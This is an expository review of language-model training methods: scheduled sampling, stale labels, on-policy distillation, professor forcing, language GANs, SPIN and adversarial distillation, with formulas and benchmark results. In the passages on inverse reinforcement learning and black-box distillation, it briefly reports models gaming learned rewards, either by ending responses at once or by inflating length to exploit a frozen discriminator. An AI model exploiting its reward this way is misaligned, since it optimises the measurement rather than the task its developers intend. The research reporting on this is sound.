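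Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the models failed to notice the errors. Accuracy still fell when the prompt stated that the solution was wrong. In a puzzle where each solution has a measurable structure, attempts made after seeing a wrong solution resembled it more closely than attempts made without it. GPT-OSS-20B also got worse as it repeatedly revised its own answers, while a majority vote among its independent answers got better.

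Cheng and colleagues' results probably differ from Sinha and colleagues' because the tasks differ. In the running-total task, a model needs only the latest total from the history, and the Qwen3 models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Cheng and colleagues' models had to read a failed attempt at the problem they were solving. Most of those attempts came from other models, so the experiment concerns errors in the context generally, not only a model's own.

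A model's earlier answers can also affect its answers to different questions. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) examines this in 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the smallest models, ten attention heads (components that carry information from earlier positions to later ones) account for the whole influence. At 70 billion parameters and above, the top ten account for only 28–40%, so a developer could not remove the influence by adjusting a small set of components.

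### How much is left for preference tuning to repair

The harm is large when mistakes take the model to prefixes that its training did not cover. A theorem in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) makes this condition explicit. It bounds a student's exposure bias only if some constant $C$ satisfies

$$d_{\text{reached}}(s) \le C \cdot d_{\text{teacher}}(s)$$

for every prefix $s$, where the two sides give how often $s$ occurs in text from the student (or from a blend of student and teacher) and in text from the teacher. If the student reaches a prefix that the teacher never writes, no constant will do, and the theorem guarantees nothing.

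A chat reply of a few hundred tokens on a familiar subject is close to the conditions that He and colleagues tested. The prefix mismatch probably accounts for a small part of what is wrong with an SFT model's replies of this kind. If preference tuning greatly improves them, it more likely does so by correcting the objective mismatch, because it rewards what people want from a whole response.

There is more left to repair in tasks with a single right answer that depends on every earlier step, such as a long calculation, and in subjects that the example responses barely covered. The same is true of agents, which work through many steps with their own earlier actions in view. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in three tests of such agents. In these settings, the model has to do more than produce fluent text. It has to detect that an earlier step was wrong and stop building on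 it.

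## Why was it not enough to feed a model its own words in training?

The direct way to fix a prefix mismatch is to train a model on prefixes it wrote itself. Researchers at Google tried this in 2015 with a method called scheduled sampling, and their system came first in an image-captioning competition. But the method changed the prefixes while keeping the original training targets, so it also trained models to write wrong continuations. Preference tuning can run into the same problem when developers apply old judgments to new text.

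### How scheduled sampling works

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, used recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time. At each position in a training text, their program does the following:

1. The model predicts the next word, and the loss compares the prediction with the word at that position in the reference text.
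2. The program flips a weighted coin. With probability $\rho$ it adds the reference word to the prefix, as in teacher forcing. Otherwise it adds a word that the model produced.
3. The program moves to the next position and repeats both steps with the longer prefix.

An untrained model's words are almost random, so training starts with $\rho$ close to 1 and lowers it over time. Bengio and colleagues propose three schedules, where $i$ counts training steps and $k$ and $c$ are constants that the developer chooses:

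| Schedule | Probability of keeping the reference word at step $i$ |
|---|---|
| Linear | $\max(\rho_{\min},\, k - ci)$ |
| Exponential | $k^i$, with $k < 1$ |
| Inverse sigmoid | $k / (k + e^{i/k})$, with $k \ge 1$ |

The inverse sigmoid stays high for a while and then drops. With $k = 1000$, for example, $\rho$ is 0.87 after 5,000 steps, 0.5 after about 6,900 and 0.11 after 9,000. Under every schedule, the target at each position is the reference word, whatever prefix the model has received.

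Bengio and colleagues trained image-captioning models on 75,000 images and tested them on 5,000 others, with five human captions per image. They compared four kinds of training prefix. BLEU-4 and CIDEr both measure overlap with the human captions, and BLEU-4 does this by counting shared runs of up to four words.

| Words in the training prefixes | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Reference words only | 28.8 | 89.5 |
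| Reference words mixed with random words | 29.2 | 90.9 |
| Reference words mixed with the model's own (scheduled sampling) | 30.6 | 92.1 |
| The model's own words only | 11.2 | 49.7 |

The random words were a test of whether any disturbance of the prefix would help. They produced 0.4 of the 1.8-point gain in BLEU-4, which suggests that most of the benefit came from practice on the model's own words. But they produced more than half of the gain in CIDEr (1.4 of 2.6 points), so part of what scheduled sampling taught was probably a general tolerance of bad prefixes. Bengio and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their parsing experiment, where the model writes out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Accuracy rose from 86.5 to 88.1, but with only 40,000 training examples they could not tell whether the method had reduced the prefix mismatch or only reduced overfitting.

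The last row is harder to explain by prefix mismatch alone. A model trained only on its own words sees the same kind of prefix in training as in use, so it should have done best, but it did far worse than all the others. Bengio and colleagues explain this by saying that a model struggles to learn the task from its own early output. They also tried flipping the coin once per caption instead of once per word, so that a whole prefix came from one source, and the results were just as poor.

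### Targets that no longer fit the prefix

Ranzato and colleagues pointed to a different cause. Suppose the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk". The fifth word of the reference is "walk", so the loss trains the model to write "I took a walk walk". The target is correct after "I took a long" but wrong after the model's own prefix. It is a *stale label*, a target written for one prefix but applied after a different one.

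If the model drops one word, every later target is misaligned with the prefix. When the program flips a coin for each word, it keeps putting reference words back into the prefix, which limits how far the prefix and the targets can drift apart. When it flips one coin per caption, the prefix can consist entirely of the model's own words, and nothing realigns it with the targets. This would explain why flipping a coin per caption did so badly.

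A speech experiment in the same paper supports this explanation. Bengio and colleagues trained a model to label each short slice of a recording with the sound it contains. The right label for a slice depends on the audio, so it stays right even if the model mislabeled earlier slices. Training only on the model's own labels worked well in this task. When it had to rely on its own previous labels, the model trained this way mislabeled 35.8% of slices, compared with 46.0% for the teacher-forced model and 34.5% for the best scheduled version. Neighboring slices often have the same label, and Bengio and colleagues suggest that the teacher-forced model had learned to rely on the previous label and made too little use of the audio. That model mislabeled only 15.0% of slices when it received the true previous labels.

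The unchanged target has a similar justification in time-series forecasting, the field it came from. Ranzato and colleagues treat scheduled sampling as a version of Data as Demonstrator, a forecasting method that Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015) introduced in *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models*. The method runs a learned model forward from the start of a recording, pairs each state the model predicts with the state that came next in the recording, adds these pairs to the training data and trains the model again. The recording takes the place of the expert that DAgger would need.

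This suits physical systems. If a model places a toy car slightly too far along its track, it makes sense to pull the next prediction back to the recorded position. Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues applied the method to slot car recordings in *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification*. On one recording, it cut the error in 300-step forecasts from 0.54 to 0.03, where the full track has length 1. On another, where the original model was already accurate, the error fell only from 0.0087 to 0.0079. They also warn that the added examples can conflict with existing ones when the same input appears with different targets. This happens all the time in text, because a model often writes a prefix that also occurs in the data with another continuation.

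Ranzato and colleagues tested the method on text, with mixed results. Compared with teacher forcing, it raised the translation score from 17.74 to 20.12 BLEU and the captioning score from 27.8 to 28.16, but lowered the summarization score from 13.01 to 12.18 on ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs shared with a reference summary.

### Huszár's proof

Huszár (2015), in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*, proved that stale labels do harm even with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to match the source exactly. He considered texts of two symbols. Let $P_1$ be the distribution of the first symbol in the data, $P(\cdot \mid z)$ that of the second symbol after a first symbol $z$, and $P_2$ that of the second symbol regardless of the first. Let $Q_1$ and $Q(\cdot \mid z)$ be the model's distributions. Apart from a constant, scheduled sampling then minimizes

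$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[P_1 \,\|\, Q_1] + \rho\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_1} D_{\mathrm{KL}}[P(\cdot \mid z) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid z)] + (1-\rho)\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q_1} D_{\mathrm{KL}}[P_2 \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid z)]$$

The term with $\rho$ covers the cases where the program keeps the true first symbol, and it is the same as in teacher forcing. The term with $1-\rho$ covers the cases where the model supplies the first symbol, $z$. The program draws $z$ independently of the reference, but the target is still the reference's second symbol. Averaged over the data, the targets after any given $z$ therefore follow $P_2$, which does not depend on $z$.

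The best model follows in two steps. Bengio and colleagues' program does not pass gradients through the sampled symbol, so only the first term trains $Q_1$, and that term is smallest when $Q_1 = P_1$. The other two terms then give $Q(\cdot \mid z)$ two different targets, with weights $\rho$ and $1-\rho$. The distribution that minimizes a weighted sum of KL divergences from fixed targets is their weighted average:

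$$Q^*(\cdot \mid z) = \rho\, P(\cdot \mid z) + (1-\rho)\, P_2$$

This equals the true distribution $P(\cdot \mid z)$ only if $\rho = 1$, which is teacher forcing, or if the second symbol does not depend on the first.

Suppose the data contain only "ab" and "ba", equally often. After "a", the right second symbol is always "b". Across all the data, though, the second symbol is "a" half the time. If the program keeps the true first symbol half the time, then

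$$Q^*(b \mid a) = \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.75$$

and the best model writes a wrong second symbol 25% of the time. The errors come from cases in which the reference is "ba" but the model has written "a". The target is still the second symbol of "ba", so the loss rewards "aa", which never occurs in the data. In general, the error rate is $(1-\rho)/2$. As the schedule phases out the true symbol, the rate approaches 50%, and the model ignores the first symbol altogether. Huszár compares such a model to a counter, because it knows only how common each symbol is at each position.

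A model trained with teacher forcing would make no errors here. A model trained on its own prefixes would also make none if the target were "b" after every "a" and "a" after every "b". The errors come from labels that don't fit the prefixes, rather than from the prefixes themselves.

Huszár's result describes what training converges to with unlimited data, so it doesn't contradict the success in captioning. He guessed that training had stopped before converging, and that a favorable mix of early stopping and scheduling had produced the gain. A real model also makes errors that the ideal model in the proof does not, and training on imperfect prefixes can prevent more of these errors than it adds through labels that no longer fit those prefixes.

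### Scheduled sampling with transformers

Transformers made the method harder to apply, because they train quickly by processing all positions of a text at once. In *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (Duckworth, Neelakantan and colleagues, 2019), generating the prefixes word by word slowed training from 47 steps per second to 0.13. Duckworth and colleagues instead had the model predict every word at once from the reference prefixes, mixed these predictions with reference words, and trained on the mixture in a second pass, which ran at 35 steps per second. *Scheduled Sampling Based on Decoding Steps for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) uses a similar two-pass design and focuses on improving the schedule.

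Words predicted after a correct prefix differ slightly from what the model would write on its own. Repeating the prediction and mixing steps brings them closer, and Duckworth and colleagues proved that enough repetitions, with no reference words mixed in, give exactly the model's own text. In a dialogue test, teacher forcing averaged 14.11 BLEU, while an even mixture averaged 14.55 after one pass and still 14.55 after ten. More realistic prefixes brought no further gain while the targets stayed the same.

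When the model trained only on its own words, the score collapsed to 5.63 with the parallel method and 3.95 with the word-by-word one. Stale labels explain the collapse better than near-random early output does, because these runs had a warm-up period of 25,000 steps, half of the total.

The gains elsewhere were uneven. In summarization, a smaller model that always picked the most probable word improved from 20.18 to 22.09 on ROUGE-2, but a larger model with beam search fell from 30.98 to 30.35. In English-to-German translation, scheduled sampling scored 28.57 BLEU, compared with 28.74 for teacher forcing, and further tuning didn't help.

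### A teacher that labels the student's text

If stale labels are the problem, training on the model's own prefixes should work once those prefixes have new labels. On-policy distillation tests this by having a small student model write a response and a stronger teacher model supply the label at every position.

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, start with a student that has already been through supervised fine-tuning, so that its text is good enough for the teacher to assess. The student $p_S$ writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The teacher $p_T$ then gives its next-token probabilities after each of the student's prefixes, and training brings the student's probabilities closer to them:

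$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{n=1}^{|y|} D\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n}) \,\|\, p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n})\big) \right]$$

Here $D$ is a measure of distance such as the KL divergence. As in scheduled sampling, gradients do not pass through the sampled text, but the target now comes from the teacher. After "I took a walk", the teacher might assign high probability to a full stop or "in", but there is no reason for it to assign high probability to a second "walk".

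Agarwal and colleagues distilled a teacher with about 3 billion parameters into students with 77 to 800 million. On average, on-policy distillation improved the students 2.1 times as much in summarization, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic as the usual distillation methods did. One of those methods also trains on the same teacher's probabilities, but over a fixed set of texts, so having a teacher does not alone explain the gain. In summarization, on-policy training on 5% of the articles, without any human-written summaries, beat that method trained on the full dataset.

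In arithmetic, performance typically improved as the share of student-written text rose above 25%, and training on the student's text alone gave the best results. The same setting had given the worst results in captioning and dialogue, where the labels were stale.

A more recent comparison, *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), isolates the effect of the prefixes better because its paired training runs differ only in whether the teacher or the student wrote them. Student prefixes raised average accuracy by 1.80 points, and by 3.55 points after distillation on texts of 4,096 tokens. The share of problems that the student solved at least once in several attempts rose by 2.11 and 2.95 points, respectively. Accuracy rose more with the long texts, as one would expect if errors compound. These comparisons use the same number of training steps. For the same amount of computation, teacher prefixes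 can be the better choice, because developers can generate them once and reuse them.

Developers have since adopted the method widely. The makers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use it, according to *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026).

### When the teacher is a poor guide

Recent experiments support Song and Zheng's warning that a teacher can give poor guidance after a student's mistakes. In *O$^2$PD* (2026), the student working alone solved 73.8% of competition mathematics problems, and the teacher working alone solved 85.8%. The teacher's accuracy fell when it had to continue a solution the student had started, and it fell further the more the student had written. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) finds a marked decline on solutions the student would have gotten wrong. It therefore uses the teacher's labels for the whole response when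 the student succeeds, but only for the opening part when the student fails.

Armandpour and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite. They estimated how often a student model would reach the right answer after each possible next token by having it complete the response many times. From this they calculated the change in probabilities that would raise the student's success rate fastest, and scored how closely the change that distillation would make matched its direction. A score of 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. For a student with 1.7 billion parameters on reading-comprehension questions, the average score was 0.058 on responses that ended in a wrong answer and 0.001 on responses that ended in a right one.

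The two findings are compatible. A teacher may do worse after a student's errors than it would alone and still choose a better continuation than the student would. When the student is heading toward a correct answer, the teacher has little to correct, and many of the differences between them are stylistic, such as "four" instead of "4". The scores are also low in both cases. Even a label made for the right prefix can contain much that is unrelated to success.

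Another option is to train the teacher first. In *Meet Students Where They Are*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collect unfinished student solutions of random lengths and use reinforcement learning to train the teacher to reach correct answers from them. They then use ordinary on-policy distillation. On mathematics benchmarks, this teacher's students did better on average than the original teacher's students. They also did better than students of a teacher trained with reinforcement learning on the tasks but not on students' unfinished solutions, so the improvement did not come only from a generally stronger teacher.

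*Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) describes a trade-off in which prefixes close to the student's own are more relevant to the student's later use, but prefixes close to the teacher's own get more reliable labels.

### Less exposure bias without the student's prefixes

*The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* describes a method that reduces exposure bias while the student trains only on the teacher's text. The paper defines exposure bias as the student's average distance from the teacher on the student's own prefixes, minus the same distance on the teacher's prefixes. This difference shrinks if the student learns to handle its own mistakes, but also if it makes fewer mistakes that lead to unfamiliar prefixes.

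The method combines two kinds of label. A *soft label* is the teacher's full set of probabilities for the next token, and a *hard label* is a single token drawn from them. At some positions, which the paper calls bridges, the next token must be exact, as with a plus or minus sign in a calculation. At others, called gardens, many tokens are acceptable. Soft labels preserve the variety useful in gardens, but a small student that imitates them can leave too much probability on dangerous tokens at bridges. Hard labels concentrate the probability on the sampled token. With unlimited data and student capacity, both kinds would lead to the same result under the usual KL loss, so the benefit of mixing them depends on limits in data or capacity.

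In a test with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student, hard labels alone gave an average benchmark score of 52.45, soft labels alone 51.87 and a fixed mixture of the two 53.56. The mixture made the student imitate the teacher less well on the teacher's prefixes, but reduced exposure bias by more than enough to compensate. It also beat on-policy distillation by 1.43% on average, using about a tenth of the training resources.

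This comparison does not show that student prefixes are useless, because the on-policy method used only soft labels, so the two methods differed in their labels as well as their prefixes. Mixed labels also outperformed soft labels when the researchers applied them to the student's own prefixes. The comparison does refute the idea that a model must train on its own text to reduce exposure bias. It is also consistent with the lesson from scheduled sampling, since the teacher's labels fit the teacher's prefixes.

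*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports another case in which on-policy training had no clear advantage. When developers combined the skills of several specialized teacher models into one student model, carefully tuned training on the teachers' text recovered those skills about as well as on-policy distillation.

### Which preference data have labels that fit

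A preference label fits if someone judged the same responses that the model now trains on. This is usually true of stored pairs in offline DPO, because an annotator read both responses in full and training uses them unchanged. The judgment therefore still applies when the model changes. The weakness of stored pairs is the prefix mismatch, since the model trains on prefixes from the stored responses rather than on ones it currently generates.

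In online DPO, the pairs contain the model's own prefixes, and the labels fit those prefixes. RLHF also scores the policy's own responses, but a reward mismatch can make those scores unreliable, much as an unfamiliar prefix can with a teacher's labels.

Some preference data reproduce the fault of scheduled sampling. For example, a developer might pair each human-written example with a new response from the model and always mark the human's version as better. The label is then decided before the model writes its response. It may usually be right at first, but once the model sometimes writes the better answer, training makes that answer less likely. Labels can also become out of date if a developer shortens or rewrites a response after annotators have compared it but keeps the original verdict.

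Even a fitting preference label contains less information than a teacher's labels, because it grades only the finished response. Armandpour and colleagues show that reward training and distillation are otherwise closely related. At a given prefix, both change the model's score for a token $j$ in proportion to

$$p_S(j)\,\big(f_j - \bar{f}\,\big)$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the average of $f$ over the student's own probabilities. In reward training, $f_j$ is the chance of success after token $j$. In distillation, it is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for $j$ minus that of the student's. A teacher can supply $f_j$ for every token in one reading, whereas reward training has to estimate it from the outcomes of many complete responses. The factor $p_S(j)$ limits both methods. If the student almost never writes the token that would correct its mistake, a single update barely raises that token's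 probability, however good the label is.

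## Can a model be trained until its text passes for real text?

Some researchers train a second network, called a discriminator, to tell the model's text from real text, and train the model until the discriminator can no longer do so. Unlike scheduled sampling and distillation, this approach sets no per-token targets on the model's own text. No reference word has to fit the model's prefix, so stale labels do not arise. The discriminator's output also serves as a learned reward, so these methods are closely related to RLHF.

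### Professor forcing

Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016), in *Professor Forcing*, applied the idea to recurrent networks, which carry a list of numbers called the hidden state from one position to the next. They ran the same network in two modes, teacher-forced on real sequences and free-running on its own output. The discriminator receives the hidden states from a stretch of a run, sometimes with the outputs as well, and estimates the probability $D(b)$ that this record $b$ comes from teacher-forced mode. Its loss is

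$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log D(b_{\text{teacher}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - D(b_{\text{free}})\big)\big]$$

The network that writes the text has a different loss:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y^*)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log D(b_{\text{free}})\big]$$

The first term is ordinary teacher forcing on a real sequence $y^*$. The second is large when the discriminator correctly classifies a free-running record as free-running. An optional third term, $-\mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(b_{\text{teacher}}))]$, also pulls the teacher-forced records toward the free-running ones. Hidden states vary smoothly with the network's parameters, so gradients can pass from the discriminator into the network without going through the discrete choice of a token.

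A weak discriminator gives misleading gradients, so Lamb and colleagues used its gradients to train the generator only while the discriminator's accuracy was above 75%. They stopped updating the discriminator when its accuracy rose above 99%, to keep it from getting too far ahead of the generator.

Professor forcing helped most with long sequences. In one handwriting test, networks trained on sequences of only 50 pen movements, enough for a few letters, had to generate 1,000. Volunteers preferred the professor-forced handwriting in 77% of 768 comparisons. Listeners rated monks' chanting synthesized with professor forcing 2.20 out of 3, compared with 1.30 for teacher forcing. The gain on text was slight. Predicting English one character at a time took 1.48 bits per character instead of 1.50, and training took three times as long. The method made no difference in predicting whole words, or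 in speech synthesis with training sequences under 100 steps.

This pattern fits the earlier evidence that the prefix mismatch matters more over long runs. The handwriting result is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the professor-forced network had free-run for 1,000 steps during training and the other network had not.

### Two directions of divergence

Huszár thought the trouble lay deeper than the prefixes. He argued that likelihood, the quantity that teacher forcing maximizes, is the wrong objective for a model whose only job is to produce realistic samples. Let $P$ be the distribution of real text and $Q$ the model's. Maximizing likelihood amounts to minimizing the forward KL divergence, on the left below. Huszár's ideal was the reverse one, on the right:

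$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[P\|Q] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[\log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right] \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}[Q\|P] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\left[\log \frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}\right]$$

The forward divergence averages over real text, so it penalizes a model for giving low probability to anything people write. The reverse divergence averages over the model's own text, so it penalizes the model for producing text that people would not write.

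Suppose people answer a question with A 49% of the time, with C 49% of the time, and with a bad answer, B, 2% of the time. A limited model has to choose between two distributions:

| Model's probabilities for A, B, C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 96%, 2%, 2% | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Likelihood favors the model that gives the bad answer a third of the time, because the other model almost never outputs C. The reverse divergence favors the model that nearly always outputs A. If a model could match $P$ exactly, both divergences would be zero and the choice between them wouldn't matter.

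Huszár reasoned that a reader finds a text unnatural when it is improbable under $P$. A model trained only to minimize improbability would repeat the single most likely text, so he added a term for variety, and the sum is the reverse KL. He judged it impractical as a training objective because it requires $P(y)$ for text the model generates, and a finite collection of real texts gives no usable estimate of that value. He recommended adversarial training, which approximately minimizes a compromise between forward and reverse KL, but warned that nobody yet knew how to apply it to discrete data.

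The penalty in RLHF runs in the reverse direction as well, because it averages over the policy's own responses. So does the whole objective. Using the reweighted reference model $\pi_r$ from the first section, one can rewrite it as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta \| \pi_r]$$

A policy that can't match $\pi_r$ will therefore tend to drop some good responses to avoid bad ones. The practical obstacle Huszár described doesn't arise here, because the reference model can compute a probability for any response.

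But the analogy stops there, because RLHF measures the model against a reference model, while Huszár measured it against human text. If the reference model often writes a certain fluent falsehood, this comparison doesn't penalize the policy for writing it just as often. The reference model learned by maximum likelihood, so it may well spread probability over implausible text in the way Huszár described, and only the reward can correct that.

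### Why adversarial text generation lost ground

From 2017, researchers published a series of papers on generative adversarial networks (GANs) for text. In SeqGAN, the best-known early one, the discriminator scores complete texts and the generator learns from those scores by reinforcement learning. Most of these papers measured the quality of samples but not their variety.

Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, showed how much this omission mattered. Developers can trade variety for quality in any language model by changing its sampling temperature $\alpha$, which turns each next-token probability $p_i$ into

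$$\frac{p_i^{1/\alpha}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\alpha}}$$

With two candidate tokens at 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes the odds to 94% and 6%. No retraining is involved.

One standard test measured how improbable generated text was under a known artificial source, so lower scores were better. SeqGAN scored 8.74 and the best adversarial model scored 6.91. Both looked like progress because an ordinary model trained by maximum likelihood scored 9.40 at temperature 1. But at temperature 0.4 the ordinary model scored 5.50, better than either adversarial model. At 0.001 it scored 4.58, even though it would repeat a single sequence forever, so a model could improve its score by losing variety.

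Caccia and colleagues therefore measured each model's quality and diversity at many temperatures and compared the whole curves. The table gives single points for news text. BLEU-5 measures how similar a model's samples are to real text, and Self-BLEU-5 measures how similar they are to each other.

| Source of the text | BLEU-5 (higher is better) | Self-BLEU-5 (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
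| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Ordinary model, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Real news | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The ordinary model beats LeakGAN in both quality and variety. SeqGAN's samples are worse than the ordinary model's but more varied, so the two can't be ranked at this one temperature and have to be compared across the sweep. Across the sweeps, the ordinary model did better than every GAN trained by reinforcement learning, including one that Caccia and colleagues built and tuned with six times as many trials. Only cooperative training, which avoids reinforcement learning, matched it, and only on the artificial data. BLEU is a crude measure (the ordinary model outscores real news), but measures based on separate language models gave the same ranking.

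The variety of a generator's output fell sharply as soon as adversarial training began. Much of the apparent gain in quality was probably the same effect that lowering the sampling temperature produces without adversarial training. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) later reported a smaller gap between adversarial and maximum-likelihood models when they were compared across a range of temperatures, and which model did better depended on the metric.

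Caccia and colleagues concluded that exposure bias was a smaller problem than the difficulties of adversarial training. That conclusion is reasonable, but their results don't measure exposure bias, because a noisy training method could have removed the prefix mismatch and still made the text worse overall. The more durable lesson is about baselines. Preference tuning can also make a model's output less varied, so a tuned model should be compared with the SFT model at its best temperature.

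### Self-play fine-tuning

In self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), the discriminator and the generator are the same language model at different stages. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start from an SFT model and its own training examples. In each round the current model $p_t$ answers the prompts, and a new model learns to prefer the example response to the generated one. The loss is that of DPO, with a constant $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$ and the last round's model as the reference. The discriminator's score is just $\lambda \log (p_{t+1}/p_t)$, so training the discriminator also produces the next generator. Under ideal conditions each round gives

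$$p_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto p_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{p_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 2$, a response four times as common in the data as in the model's output doubles in weight. Once the two distributions match, the responses' weights stop changing.

The example response is always labeled the winner here. The previous section found the same pattern in some preference data, where it was a fault. It isn't a fault for imitation, because the label means only that the response came from the dataset, which remains true however good the model gets. The label is wrong only if someone takes it to mean that the response is better.

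Over four rounds of SPIN, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, while further SFT on the same data added less than one point. By the second round, SPIN had overtaken a DPO model trained on about 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4. OpenAI's models had generated the supposedly human target dialogues, so some of the gain may be distillation from a stronger model. The main experiments did not vary the sampling temperature, so they don't show how much of the gain an SFT model sampled at a lower temperature would have matched.

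### Rewards inferred from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from examples of good behavior and infers a reward that would explain them. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried an adversarial version and had trouble keeping it stable. A model could avoid negative rewards from the discriminator by ending its response immediately, and when the rewards were positive, it often wrote to the maximum length.

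Their preferred method, a form of IQLearn, has no separate discriminator. The model's raw scores for the next token also define a value $v(s)$ for each prefix $s$, and the loss at each token $a$ is

$$-\log \pi(a \mid s) + \lambda\big(v(s) + \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma v(s')\big)^2$$

where $s'$ is the prefix after adding $a$, and $\gamma$ discounts later values. The quantity in the large brackets acts as the token's reward. With $\lambda = 0$ this is teacher forcing. With a larger $\lambda$, the probability of a token also has to agree with how much it changes the value of the prefix, so information about later tokens reaches earlier ones.

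Wulfmeier and colleagues did run the temperature comparison, citing Caccia and colleagues' result. On summarization, arithmetic and translation, IQLearn did better than maximum likelihood at low temperatures, but maximum likelihood still gave some of the best combinations of quality and variety in the lower-accuracy range. In translation with beam search, IQLearn raised the test score from 32.3 BLEU to between 33.7 and 35.7, depending on $\lambda$.

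All of this came from fixed data, without prefixes the model had generated. Adding the model's own samples made its output more varied but barely improved its accuracy in arithmetic, so the improvement over teacher forcing came mainly from a better objective. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that a language model learns less from its own attempts than a robot that can step back, because the model can't return to the exact prefix it had before a mistake. In a toy task, learning from its own attempts raised the learner's success rate by over 11% when it could undo a wrong move, and by much less when it couldn't.

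### Adversarial distillation

Full adversarial training returned in late 2025 because companies often sell access to a model's text but not to its token probabilities, which ordinary on-policy distillation requires. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used a discriminator in place of those probabilities. The discriminator is a reward model, as in RLHF, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss to score the teacher's response above the student's. Unlike the usual reward model, it keeps training alongside the student. When they froze it, the student began exploiting it after about 300 steps, producing responses of up to 1,300 tokens.

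Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the ideal discriminator of this kind gives a response the score

$$\log \frac{\tau(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $\tau$ is the teacher, $\pi$ the student and $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Averaged over the student's own responses, the first term is exactly $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\|\tau]$. So an ideal discriminator supplies the reverse divergence that Huszár thought out of reach, from samples alone, with a teacher model in the place of human text.

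Chi and colleagues' adversarially trained 14-billion-parameter student scored 52.1 with GPT-4o as judge, compared with 50.6 after plain fine-tuning on the teacher's text and 51.7 for the teacher, GPT-5-Chat. Human raters also usually preferred the adversarially trained students. But the 14-billion-parameter student's responses averaged 439 tokens and the teacher's 329, and the judge's instructions included rating the level of detail, so length may explain part of the lead. Chi and colleagues also sampled everything at temperature 0.8. Comparing models at a single temperature is misleading when one of them concentrates on fewer kinds of output, as the adversarial student does in their toy experiment.

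Ma and colleagues retested the method by always picking the most probable token, which removes any advantage a model gets from being less random. The method still beat plain fine-tuning by an average of 0.1 to 2.4 points, depending on the student and the judge, so some of the gain seems real. Neither study compared the variety of responses across temperatures. Ma and colleagues gained another 1.0 to 2.0 points by drawing half of the discriminator's comparisons from earlier versions of the student, so that it could still detect their faults.

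A discriminator may also learn to judge style instead of quality of reasoning if it is trained only to separate expert text from model text, as *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, give evidence that capable judges can overcome this problem. Their judge is a language model that sees only final answers, and the generator's only reward is the judge's estimate of whether an answer is real. Like Lamb and colleagues, they pause the judge's training when it becomes too accurate. This worked as well as rewarding correct answers directly when the task was multiplying four-digit numbers. On a harder arithmetic puzzle in code, training with a 32-billion-parameter judge gave better results than direct rewards after 4,000 steps. They suggest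 that once the generator has copied the superficial features of real answers, the judge has only deeper ones left to use. These tasks suit the method because an answer that is indistinguishable from the correct one is correct.

### Matching the data or improving on it

For an essay or a piece of advice, passing for real text is a more modest goal. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of target responses limits how good a model SPIN can produce. A model that matches its data exactly is, on average, as good as the data. It can do somewhat better by favoring likelier responses, as it does at a low temperature, but only if those responses are also better. An ideal discriminator gives a low score to any response that the source of the real text would almost never write, even if that response is better than anything the source does write.

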